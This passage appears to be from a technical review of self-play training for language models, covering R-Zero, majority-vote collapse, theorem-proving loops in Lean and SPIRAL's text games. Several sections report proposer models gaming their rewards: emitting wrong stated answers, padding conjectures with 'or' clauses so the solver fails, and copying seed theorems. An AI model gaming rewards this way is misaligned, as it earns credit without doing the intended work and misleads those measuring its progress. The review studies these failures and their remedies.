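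The program subtracts a penalty for near-duplicates from this reward. It groups questions that share many word sequences, and each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128 questions, the penalty would be 0.25 for each of 32 near-copies and less than 0.01 for a question unlike any other.

### An ill-posed question that earns full reward

Suppose the proposer writes the question "Buses leave every 10 minutes from 9:00 to 10:00. How many buses leave?" The answer is 7 if the 10:00 bus counts and 6 if it does not. The table uses invented answers to compare this question with two sound ones.

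| Question | Ten answers from the solver | a | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous bus question | 7 five times, 6 four times, 10 once | 0.5 | 1.0 | The solver trains to answer 7 |
| Sound question with a common mistake | The mistake five times, the right answer four times, another answer once | 0.5 | 1.0 | The solver trains to make the mistake |
| Sound, very hard question | The right answer twice, eight different wrong answers | 0.2 | 0.4 | The filter removes it |

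The vote gives the right answer to the third question, but the filter discards the question. Huang and colleagues describe the filter as quality control, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or its majority answer is unreliable. The filter cannot catch an ambiguous question if the solver's answers split evenly between two readings.

The same band of three to seven matching answers also creates a conflict. The solver learns more from questions that split its answers than from those it answers almost unanimously, but the majority answers to split questions are less trustworthy and may rest on three votes out of ten. With an independent verifier, the correct answer can be certain even when the solver is unsure.

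### Three rounds of gains and a fall

The loop improves models at first. The project's web page, also called *R-Zero*, reports that three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter version's average from 49.2% to 54.7%. The first round produced most of the gain, adding 5.5 of the 6.5 points for the 4B model and 4.2 of the 5.5 for the 8B model.

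Some of the gain did not depend on training the proposer. When solvers practised on questions from an untrained proposer, the 4B model reached 44.4%, which was about a quarter of the way to its full gain, and the 8B model reached 51.9%, about half of the way. In a later edition of the paper, the averages differ slightly and the untrained proposer accounts for two-thirds of the 8B gain. In Absolute Zero, the untrained proposer accounted for even more of the gain.

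Huang and colleagues also continued the 4B run for a fourth round and tried a version in which one model plays both roles. They had Google's Gemini judge 500 questions per round to estimate how often the majority answer was right.

| Round | Two models: test average | Two models: correct majority answers | One model: test average | One model: correct majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
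| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

By the third round, more than half of the majority answers in the two-model run were wrong, yet its test average was at its peak. The true error rate is uncertain, because a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated 63% of a smaller sample of third-round answers correct. Accuracy declined steadily according to both judges.

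Wrong answers do not fully explain the fall. A 0.6B model started to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its majority answers were still right, whereas the 4B model kept improving until fewer than half of its majority answers were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model training only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its own biases. Their tests of single components are consistent with this. Removing the near-duplicate penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 3.3 points, while removing the filter lowered it by 1.7.

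Training on human-written problems after R-Zero still helped. The 4B base model scored 49.0% after training on a labelled mathematics set, about the same as with R-Zero alone, and 51.3% after two rounds of R-Zero followed by the labelled set. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small amount of human data to the loop itself. This delayed the plateau and raised the 8B model's mathematics average by 3.0 points over R-Zero's.

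### What majority-vote training converges to

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared methods that reward a model without using correct answers. Some reward confident output, and others, including R-Zero's solver training, reward agreement among several answers. In their theoretical analysis, all rewards drawn from the model's own output push it towards a sharper version of its starting distribution. The model comes to give its preferred answer nearly every time and learns no new answers.

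A hypothetical set of 100 problems shows both the early gain and its limit. On each of 60 problems, the model gives the right answer 70% of the time. On each of the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%.

| | Average solve rate | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54% | nearly 100 |
| After complete sharpening | 60% | 60 |

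The average rises by 6 points even though the model gets worse on the other 40 problems, where it can no longer reach the correct answers by chance. If the model had started with a wrong preference on 60 problems and a right one on 40, the same training would have lowered the average from 46% to 40%.

In the experiments of He and colleagues, scores under these rewards consistently rose and then fell. The model's initial tendencies determined when the fall began, and engineering choices did not prevent it. The exception was training on small sets of problems, which avoided collapse even when every initial preference was wrong. Unlike most of these methods, R-Zero has a proposer that keeps changing the questions. However, new questions do not correct errors in the majority vote, and the declining accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers suggests that the questions made the vote less reliable as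 they became harder.

*CoVerRL* calls the same failure a "consensus trap". Its one model alternates between writing answers and checking them, and the checker learns to remove wrong answers that the model gives consistently. The majority vote also supplies the checker's training signal, so the remedy depends on the majority being right often enough at the start.

### A proposer that stopped changing

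The loop's weaknesses include repetitive questions as well as wrong answers. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran R-Zero's loop for five rounds and measured the questions after each one. Their solver trained on the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority vote, so the replication was not exact.

Between the first and second rounds, the measure called mean difficulty rose from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model and from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model. The name is misleading because the measure seems to be the share of solver answers that agree, so a higher value means easier questions. At 0.92, a typical question is far outside the 0.3 to 0.7 band that the solver trains on. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions were in that band. One question from that round asked how many batches of cookies Sarah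 must bake to get 60, given 5 trays of 12 per batch.

Variety stalled at the same time. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct types of question a set contains, counting identical copies as one type. For the 8B model it was 40.0 after the first round and 42.2 for all five rounds together, so the last four rounds added about two types. A measure based on shared wording showed no change throughout.

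It is unclear why the proposer drifted towards easy questions. Under the published formula, a question gets no reward if all the solver's answers agree. Yet Dineen and colleagues show easy questions whose stated answer is wrong. In one, John has 50 dollars and buys a 10-dollar ice cream, and the stated answer for how much he has left is 50. All ten solver attempts gave 40. Dineen and colleagues say that such questions get the maximum reward, which contradicts the formula. The proposer's stated answers went from 81% correct in the first round to 38% in the fifth, while its score on mathematics tests hardly changed. This is what one would expect if wrong stated answers were rewarded.

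### Games and language

Dineen and colleagues trace the problem to a difference between games and language. The rules of a game decide who wins, so an opponent must find positions that are hard to play to trouble a strong player, and can keep doing so only by improving. No rules decide whether a question in ordinary language is hard, so a proposer can write questions that cause errors or disagreement without understanding why they are hard, and then keep reusing the same template.

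The bus question, for example, splits the solver's answers because it is ambiguous, and the proposer can write it without knowing any mathematics that the solver doesn't. In Go, a player gains nothing from a confusing position unless that player can win from it.

The hypothesis explains the early stall better than the easy questions, since a proposer that had learned to cause disagreement should have kept agreement near one half. It also oversimplifies games. KataGo's attackers beat it with a single trick that amateurs can counter, although they still had to win under the rules.

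To test their idea, Dineen and colleagues had their program set the probability of a random part of the proposer's vocabulary to zero for each batch, except for tokens needed for formatting. A proposer that relies on the words "cookies" and "trays" will sometimes have to do without them, and it cannot settle on fixed substitutes because the next batch has a different mask. The researchers compare this with the random noise in AlphaZero's search and with OpenAI Five's randomised games.

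The table gives each solver's average over six mathematics tests after five rounds.

| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| R-Zero's loop, full vocabulary | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% of vocabulary masked | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% of vocabulary masked | 36.5% | 43.8% |

With the 8B model, five rounds of ordinary training gained half a point, and the stronger mask added another 4.4 points. With the 4B model, the best mask added one point and the stronger one hurt performance, perhaps because a small model cannot write coherent questions without a quarter of its vocabulary.

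The 4.4-point gain is an average that gives six tests equal weight, and 83% of it comes from three tests with only 30 or 40 questions each. On the three larger tests, with 500 to 1,319 questions, the mean gain was 1.5 points, and the score on MATH500 fell.

A separate experiment suggests that the questions themselves improved. Dineen and colleagues had a stronger model check the final question sets, kept the 20% to 31% of questions whose answers it confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each filtered set. Training on the masked proposer's questions gave an average of 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary proposer's.

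The mask increases variety but doesn't check answers. At 8B, the final round yielded 1,408 questions inside the difficulty band, up from 510. Of these, 325 had a correct stated answer, up from 163, so the share with a correct answer fell from 32% to 23%. The researchers regard variety and correctness as separate problems and suggest adding stronger verification to the mask.

### Different wording, same skill

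Li, He and colleagues found in *R-Diverse* (2026) that R-Zero's near-duplicate penalty can fall while repetition rises. They identify two causes. The penalty compares a question only with others in its batch, so the proposer can return to question types it used in earlier rounds. It also compares wording, so it can miss questions that share few words but require the same method.

For example, in one question a farm's chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs, and the answer is the number of rabbits. In another, a car park holds 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels in total, and the answer is the number of cars. Both reduce to x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, which give y = 12.

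To detect such pairs, Li and colleagues have a coding model turn each question into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral names in place of rabbits and cars. They then compare the programs. They also keep a memory of all earlier rounds and penalise a question that is too similar to any single past question or to past questions on average. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set.

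After five rounds, the 4B model averaged 52.6% in mathematics and the 8B model 56.5%. R-Zero's best results, after three rounds, were 49.1% and 54.7%. With both methods stopped at three rounds, the lead at 8B was only 0.7 points, so the main benefit is that training keeps improving the model for longer. Solver training still relies on majority answers. Greater variety may postpone the fall that He and colleagues describe, but five rounds are too few to show whether it can prevent that fall.

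### Filtering tasks or changing the reward

Most of these remedies adjust the proposer's reward or its output. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of which tasks enter the training set matters more. They used tasks that a program can check, so that they could switch the check on and off. The solver predicts the output of either a Python program, much as in Absolute Zero, or a program in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations.

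With the filter on, a task entered training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any task the system could read was included. The rewards also varied. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

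| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Artificial language, filter on | Artificial language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Claimed output | True output | – | 0.6% | – | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

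Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the other task. With the filter on, every combination of rewards improved on these scores, even when neither role's reward used the true output. With the filter off, every combination fell to almost zero on the Python task.

Rewarding agreement fails without a filter because the easiest way to agree is to give the same answer every time. If 10 of 16 attempts answer 7 and 6 answer 8, the first group earns 10/16 and the second 6/16, so training favours 7 whatever the true output is. Once all 16 agree, they all earn 1, and no difference in reward remains to correct a wrong answer. Rewarding the true output failed on Python because the proposer wrote programs whose output depends on chance or on how Python displays a number, so there was no stable answer to learn. The artificial language does not allow such programs, and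 a solver trained on true outputs there stayed near its starting score even without a filter.

Pu and colleagues also report that, paradoxically, the solver collapses faster with a proposer that knows the true outputs than with one that relies on its own claims, when the filter is off and the solver is rewarded for agreement. The better-informed proposer writes clean, well-structured programs. The solver's attempts most easily settle on one answer for such programs, and the reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct. On the Python task, the effect was on the speed of collapse, and both runs ended near zero. On the artificial language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 38% against 18%.

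A leaky filter can be detected before the test score collapses. When the researchers let in 5% of the tasks that had failed the check, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. The solver's score on separate test tasks of the same kind collapsed only when the leak reached about 40%.

These results do not apply directly to R-Zero, whose filter also depends on the solver's agreement and so cannot act as an outside check. A stronger model could do the checking, as in the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, but then only questions that model can answer would be usable. Pu and colleagues find that even with a strict filter, learning levels off because the proposer can invent only so many new problems. An exact checker such as Lean removes the wrong answers, but a proposer can still collapse when one is used.

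## Self-Guided Self-Play: conjectures as steps toward unsolved theorems

Formal proof is the kind of reasoning that most resembles a board game. Lean checks each step of a proof against fixed rules, much as the rules of Go determine the winner, so checking the solver's work requires neither a stored answer nor a majority vote. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that the proposer's work is also simpler, since it only has to state a theorem, whereas a proposer for robot training would have to supply a simulated world, a goal and a way to score attempts.

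A game of Go always ends with a result, but when eight attempts at a proof fail, the statement may be false, or true but too hard for the solver. Lean also checks only whether the proof is correct, not whether the theorem was worth stating. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises such as x > 3 and x < 2, so a proposer could write endless theorems with such premises, and Lean would accept a short proof of each.

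### AlphaProof and STP

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which trained on problems machine-translated into Lean. There were 80 million translated statements, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025), and they came from about 1 million problems in ordinary language, according to a summary of the paper on the DAIR.AI Academy website. That is about 80 Lean statements per problem, so most of them must be alternative versions of the same problems. AlphaProof can also train at test time on variants of the problem it is trying to solve, written by a fixed Gemini model. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

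Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP, 2025) trains its proposer as well as its solver. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has proved, the proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related theorem, as Chen and Li (2026) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. The new theorem should lie just beyond the solver's current ability, according to *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on another prover. Although an exact checker verifies the proofs, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures concentrate on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and Chen and Li mention that STP needs filters to remove artificially complicated ones.

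### Three roles and a product of two scores

Bailey and colleagues, whose team includes both of STP's developers, designed Self-Guided Self-Play to stop this drift. It starts from a fixed set of target theorems and tries to prove as many as possible. A solver, a proposer and a third model called the guide all begin as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

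1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes one theorem that should be easier and should help to prove it.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in half of its attempts or fewer.
4. The guide scores the new theorems, and the proposer trains on a reward that combines this score with the solver's results.

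If s is the solve rate and G is the guide's score, the proposer's reward is

r = (1 − s) × G

The first factor is the same as in Absolute Zero, except that it becomes zero for the easiest 30% of the round's conjectures as well as for those the solver never proves. The guide judges how relevant the conjecture is to its target (0 to 5), how complex its conclusion is (0 to 4) and whether it has redundant premises (0 or 1). Its score is

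G = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

and a complexity of 3 or 4 makes G zero whatever the relevance. The highest possible G is 8. The invented conjectures below show how the two factors interact, assuming that none falls among the easiest 30%.

| Conjecture | Proved | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | G | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lemma that helps with the target | 2 of 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
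| Cluttered statement on the same subject | 2 of 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Four unrelated claims joined by "or" | 1 of 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very helpful lemma, too hard to prove | 0 of 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's reward would treat the first two conjectures alike and give the most to the third.

The guide's rubric contains a good deal of human judgement. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, noted flaws in the conjectures, and told the guide to mark down any that had them. Because the original model produced a readable score only 54.7% of the time, they also trained the guide briefly on 2,048 examples of well-formatted reviews, then kept it fixed.

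### Results on 3,323 theorems

The targets came from a large collection of school and competition problems that other researchers had translated into Lean by machine. Such translation often produces statements that nobody can prove, so Bailey and colleagues discarded any statement whose negation one of two existing provers could prove. They also used these provers to discard the easy theorems. They drew 5,000 of the remaining statements at random and removed the 1,677 that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, which left 3,323. Some false statements probably remain, so even a perfect solver might not reach 100%.

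The main run made about 8 million proof attempts and went through the targets more than 230 times. Bailey and colleagues compared it with plain reinforcement learning, in which the solver trains on the targets in the same way but without conjectures. They estimated where each method would level off by fitting the S-shaped curve described earlier to the share of targets the solver had proved at least once. The fitted ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 7% higher, and the run passed the plain method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

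Plain training left 1,346 of the targets unproved. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of these, about 130 theorems. Plain training's score on this set is zero by definition, because the researchers included only theorems it had failed to prove. Its run was also only half as long, at 4 million attempts. A second plain run with a different random seed would probably have proved some of them too.

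How many more theorems plain training could have proved with extra compute depends on whether "7% higher" means percentage points or a relative difference. Plain training had proved 59.5% of all targets when it stopped. If the gap is 7 percentage points below the fitted 67.1% for the full method, its ceiling was about 60%, and it had almost reached it. If the gap is relative, the ceiling is nearer 63%, and a longer run would eventually have added about 100 theorems.

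After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover could within four attempts each. The smaller model had tried each target well over a thousand times and trained on its successes, so the result does not show that it is the better prover in general. Bailey and colleagues measured success only on the targets, not on theorems that the run had never seen. The comparison shows that a small model can make substantial progress on theorems chosen in advance if the run is long. Self-Guided Self-Play also overtook STP after about 1 million attempts.

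Some evidence suggests the conjectures served as steps towards their targets. For the last 300 targets the solver proved, the share of rounds that yielded a usable conjecture rose as the proof came closer. The same pattern would appear if the solver were getting better at everything, so the experiments that remove one part at a time are more informative.

### Removing one part at a time

| Version | Targets proved | Effect on the conjectures |
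|---|---|---|
| Full method | Fitted ceiling 67.1% | Stayed about as long and as simple as the targets |
| No guide | Fitted ceiling 65.5% | Over 80% became "or" statements |
| Proposer not trained | More than plain training, fewer than without the guide | Usable ones became scarcer |
| No targets shown and no guide | No more than plain training | Hard, but no help with the targets |
| Different training rule for the solver | No more than that rule achieves alone | The proposer earned too little reward to learn |

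Without the guide, the conclusions of the proposer's conjectures grew to nearly ten times the usual length after about 4 million attempts, and most of them joined several claims with "or". Fewer than 10% of the targets have that form. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so a long one can keep the solver searching for a part it can prove. This probably makes the solver fail on some attempts, which earns the proposer a reward without any new mathematics. With the guide, the proposer could still produce a useful step late in the run. For a target about the sides of a triangle, it wrote a version that assumed an order for their lengths, which is one of the cases a proof of the target must cover.

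The rubric gives such "or" statements a score of zero, so their absence from the full method is unsurprising. The effect on the number of theorems proved was small. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences within 1.1% because the fitted ceilings vary by about that much. If each ceiling is uncertain by 1.1 points, the gap between them is uncertain by about 1.6 points, which is the size of the gap itself. The full method did lead at every stage of training, so the guide probably helps a little. The collapse began so late that a shorter experiment would have missed it.

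Showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered much more. The version without targets also lacks a guide, so the fair comparison is with the version that lacks only the guide. That version clearly beat plain training, while the version without targets did not. The proposer in the version without targets wrote many difficult theorems, but their difficulty alone did not make them useful.

Leaving the proposer untrained, as AlphaProof does at test time, helped at first. But the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer tended to write, and training then amounted to plain reinforcement learning on the targets. In Absolute Zero, training with an untrained proposer kept most of the gain, probably because the proposer shared its parameters with the solver and so changed as the solver learned. Here the two are separate models, so an untrained proposer stays fixed.

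The last experiment replaced the solver's training rule with CISPO, which compares the attempts in a group much as GRPO does. Khatri and colleagues had found that CISPO reached the highest scores in long runs of ordinary training. Here, the solver's output quickly lost variety, and the solver came to prove each theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it did not learn, and the run did no better than CISPO without conjectures. Either the proposer or the solver can therefore stop the other from learning. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO might still work with an added term that rewards varied output.

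### A proposer that copied its seed

*CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 targets but gave its proposer seeds, which were theorems the solver had already proved. Its gradient reward measured how well the proof of each conjecture aligned with the proof of its seed, so the easiest way for the proposer to score well was to repeat the seed. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures that qualified for a reward were near-copies of their seeds. In a check at round 39, 77.5% differed from their seeds only in names and spacing.

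The team then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap between the conjecture's words and symbols and the seed's. A near-copy with an alignment of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 now receives a reward of 0.095, while a conjecture with an alignment of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.3 receives 0.42. From round 60 on, copies made up less than 0.5% of the conjectures.

After 150 rounds, this version had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for a version that rewards only difficulty. Each version was run only once. This version reached the other's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but progress is slow late in such a run, so a lead of a few theorems can look like a large saving in compute.

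Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the copying version had proved three more targets than the version that rewards difficulty, even though most of its conjectures were copies for much of that time. Much of the progress in this setting may therefore come from the solver's repeated attempts at the targets, and the conjectures may add less than the proposer's sophisticated reward would suggest.

### Specifications for Rust programs

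Formal checking also works for software. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The proposer writes a specification, which states mathematically what inputs a program may receive and what its output must satisfy. The solver writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Verus accepts the program only if the proof covers every allowed input, whereas ordinary tests cover only some.

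Verus can reject a correct program when it cannot verify the proof, so penalising the solver for every rejection would punish some correct work. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained the solver only on accepted solutions. They kept the proposer's parameters fixed and prompted it with 12 past specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's latest results, asking for a new one at a given level. The labels gave only rough control over difficulty, with the solver succeeding on 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

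Self-play started from 274 specifications that trace back to problems written by people. The solver was a general coding model with 3 billion parameters, and the team tested it on two other problem sets, MBPP and HumanEval.

| Training | MBPP, first attempt | HumanEval, first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The 274 specifications only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| With self-play | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| With self-play, but training on unchecked solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

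Without the checker, thousands of extra tasks barely improved results on one test and worsened them on the other. Showing the proposer the same 12 examples every time, instead of a changing selection, lowered the average score across all tests by 10.6%, and removing the difficulty labels lowered it by 5.6%. As in Absolute Zero, the variety of the tasks mattered more than controlling their difficulty.

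The team also found that training on a fixed number of tasks works better when the proposer writes them in stages. The first-attempt score on the original 274 problems was 21.0% when the proposer wrote 1,000 new specifications all at once, and 42.3% when it wrote them in five batches of 200, with training after each. The adaptive curriculum therefore has a large advantage here, even though the proposer adapts only through its prompt.

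### Conditions for endless growth

Chen and Li asked when a loop of this kind can keep expanding what the solver can prove. They picture all theorems as a network in which a link joins two theorems if any solver of a given type would prove both with similar success. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- The solver starts with some theorems whose proofs it has.
- After training on theorems with known proofs, it proves all but a small share ε of that kind with a success rate of at least p.
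- The success rates of two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The proposer can find all the theorems linked to a given one.
- The network is infinite, and for any finite group of theorems, at least a fixed share 1/κ of the links from its members lead outside the group.

In each round the proposer steps from a proved theorem to a randomly chosen neighbour. If the solver proves the first with success rate p, it proves the neighbour with at least p/2, so a few attempts will usually find a proof. The solver then trains on the new theorems, which raises its success on them, and the next round starts from there. Chen and Li prove that after t rounds the number of theorems within the solver's reach is at least a constant multiplied by

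((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

The guaranteed number grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²). Suppose each theorem has four neighbours and the network branches like a tree, so that κ is 2. The limit on ε is then 12.5%. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% a round and doubles roughly every four rounds. If ε is 10%, it grows by only 6% a round.

The last assumption excludes some ways of producing infinitely many theorems. The statements 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and so on form a chain, and a stretch of a thousand has only two links to the rest. The share of links leading outside shrinks as the stretch gets longer, so the guarantee does not apply.

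The number of theorems the solver proves can also grow forever without the solver reaching all of them. Chen and Li acknowledge that the theorems counted could be mostly unimportant and closely related. They therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of those the solver can prove, and a proposer that favours neighbours which spread out in the network.

The third assumption seems the hardest to satisfy in practice. A theorem that needs a new idea may have no easier neighbour that a solver could reach it from, in which case exploring at random from known theorems would not help. Self-Guided Self-Play tries to build the missing steps by working back from the target. The theory covers only a proposer that explores at random, so it does not settle whether working backwards can succeed.

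### General models at work on Lean

The system *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove hard theorems without this training. It is a harness, a program that lets an existing language model edit a Lean file, read the errors, search the library of known results and try again. After a failed submission, a model summarizes the attempt, and work continues from the summary until Lean accepts a proof or the money runs out. Because *h1* trains no model, it has no training problems of its own. The models it uses, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were trained on whatever their developers used.

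With GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, it matched AlphaProof's 50 proofs on a sample of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, at an estimated cost of under $0.30 per problem. AlphaProof is an older system, and the newer model may have seen some of the solutions in ordinary text. The result still raises doubts about the need for specialised provers, because a general model with good access to Lean reached the same score without dedicated training on 80 million statements. Such training may still be useful, since developers may use similar methods on the general models.

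Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 statements marked as open problems, and it settled eight. It disproved several others in a few lines, which showed that they had been mistranslated. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary condition. A self-play loop aimed at that statement would have kept writing conjectures as steps toward something false.

### Targets that people choose

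Self-Guided Self-Play is less open-ended than self-play in chess or Go. The proposer writes conjectures only for targets that the solver has not yet proved, so each proved target reduces the supply of new practice. If the solver proved all 3,323 targets, the proposer would have no targets left to write conjectures for. Someone would then have to add harder theorems, as with any other problem set.

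Each target can provide much more training material than a stored problem, however. A theorem that the solver kept failing to prove prompted a new conjecture in each of more than 230 rounds, and the solver could learn from many of these conjectures. Mathematicians' many unproved conjectures could also serve as targets. If a finite supply of targets limits the method, that limit depends on which questions people can ask, whether or not they can answer them.

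Bailey and colleagues judged every version by the number of targets it proved, including the one trained without targets. With a proposer free to explore, that version's solver may have learned mathematics that the targets do not test, so the experiment does not show that people have to set the direction.

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) trained an agent without targets set by humans in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*. The agent starts with three axioms and one rule of inference for propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "implies". At first it combines these at random. Whenever it fully derives a formula, it records the formula as a theorem, trains on the steps that led there, and may later choose the theorem as a goal. It can therefore learn how to prove something else even when an attempt misses its goal.

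The agent also turns some of its theorems into single steps for later proofs. It selects general theorems that it has trouble proving again. For example, it prefers "A implies A" to "(B implies C) implies (B implies C)", because the second is a special case of the first. It proved tens of thousands of theorems, including some human-written problems that the researchers used only for testing. Language models also proved more theorems when their prompts included the selected ones.

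People still supplied the axioms and decided what makes a theorem worth keeping, but they did not direct the search. But the search was confined to propositional logic, where a truth table (a list of every combination of true and false) can settle any statement. No such procedure exists for mathematics as a whole. Minimo, another system that began from axioms alone, had a similar problem to STP's proposer. Chen and Li report that its conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

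## SPIRAL and self-play on code: giving language models real opponents

Unlike a proposer, which can set problems it cannot solve, an opponent in a game has to find good moves itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play simple text games against themselves. Other teams kept the roles of proposer and solver but set them against each other, for instance by rewarding the proposer for adding software bugs that the solver struggles to fix.

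### Three small games

SPIRAL uses noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation for self-play. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a deck of three and can bet one extra chip on having the higher card. Simple Negotiation is a bargaining game in which players have incomplete information.

One model plays both sides. On each turn it receives the state of the game as text, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move, which a program carries out. The players receive no reward until the game ends. The winner then gets 1 and the loser −1, and if the game is a draw, both get 0.

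Some roles win more often than others, so a raw result is a noisy signal. For each role in each game, the program therefore keeps a running average b of the results R and trains on the difference

A = R − b

Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses wins 60% of games, loses 20% and draws the rest. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. Subtracting each player's average makes a win count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, who wins less often. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

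The games are tiny. Kuhn poker uses three cards, so it has six possible deals, and each deal has five possible betting sequences, which makes only 30 possible hands. Unlike Go, these games soon run out of new positions, and most of the variety in training comes from the reasoning the model writes before each move.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against an opponent that played random moves led to collapse. Training against an existing language model, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

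| Training step | Win rate against fixed Gemini | Win rate in self-play, against the version 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The last column is what the symmetry of self-play predicts, so it shows that the opponent keeps pace, not that either side improves. The team attributes the plateau against Gemini to the model exploiting a fixed player's weaknesses. A shortage of training signal cannot fully explain the plateau, because a model that wins 62.5% of its games still gets a good mixture of wins and losses.

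### What transfers to mathematics

SPIRAL's main claim is that practice at these games improves scores on unrelated tests. The table shows the average over eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, some models learned by imitating 25,000 winning games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
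| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

On the six mathematics tests alone, the 4B model's average rose from 32.4% to 42.9%. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a game with 30 possible hands, raised the overall average to 43.4%, about 90% of the full gain. The model therefore probably didn't learn much mathematics from the games. More likely, they brought out abilities it already had.

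The gains were large for the base models and small for the two models that had already been trained further. Part of the base models' gain may therefore come from learning the expected answer format, as in the single-problem experiments.

Base models' scores also depend heavily on how a team runs the test. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which describes another self-play method, reports results for the same two Qwen models. The untrained 4B model scored 42.3% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, in SPICE's set-up. In SPIRAL's set-up it scored 29.4% before training and 42.6% after. The untrained 8B model scored 49.3% in SPICE's set-up, above the 46.3% that SPIRAL reports after training. On MATH500, the untrained models scored higher in SPIRAL's set-up, so SPIRAL's tests were not consistently harsher. But a gain measured in one set-up could be smaller in another.

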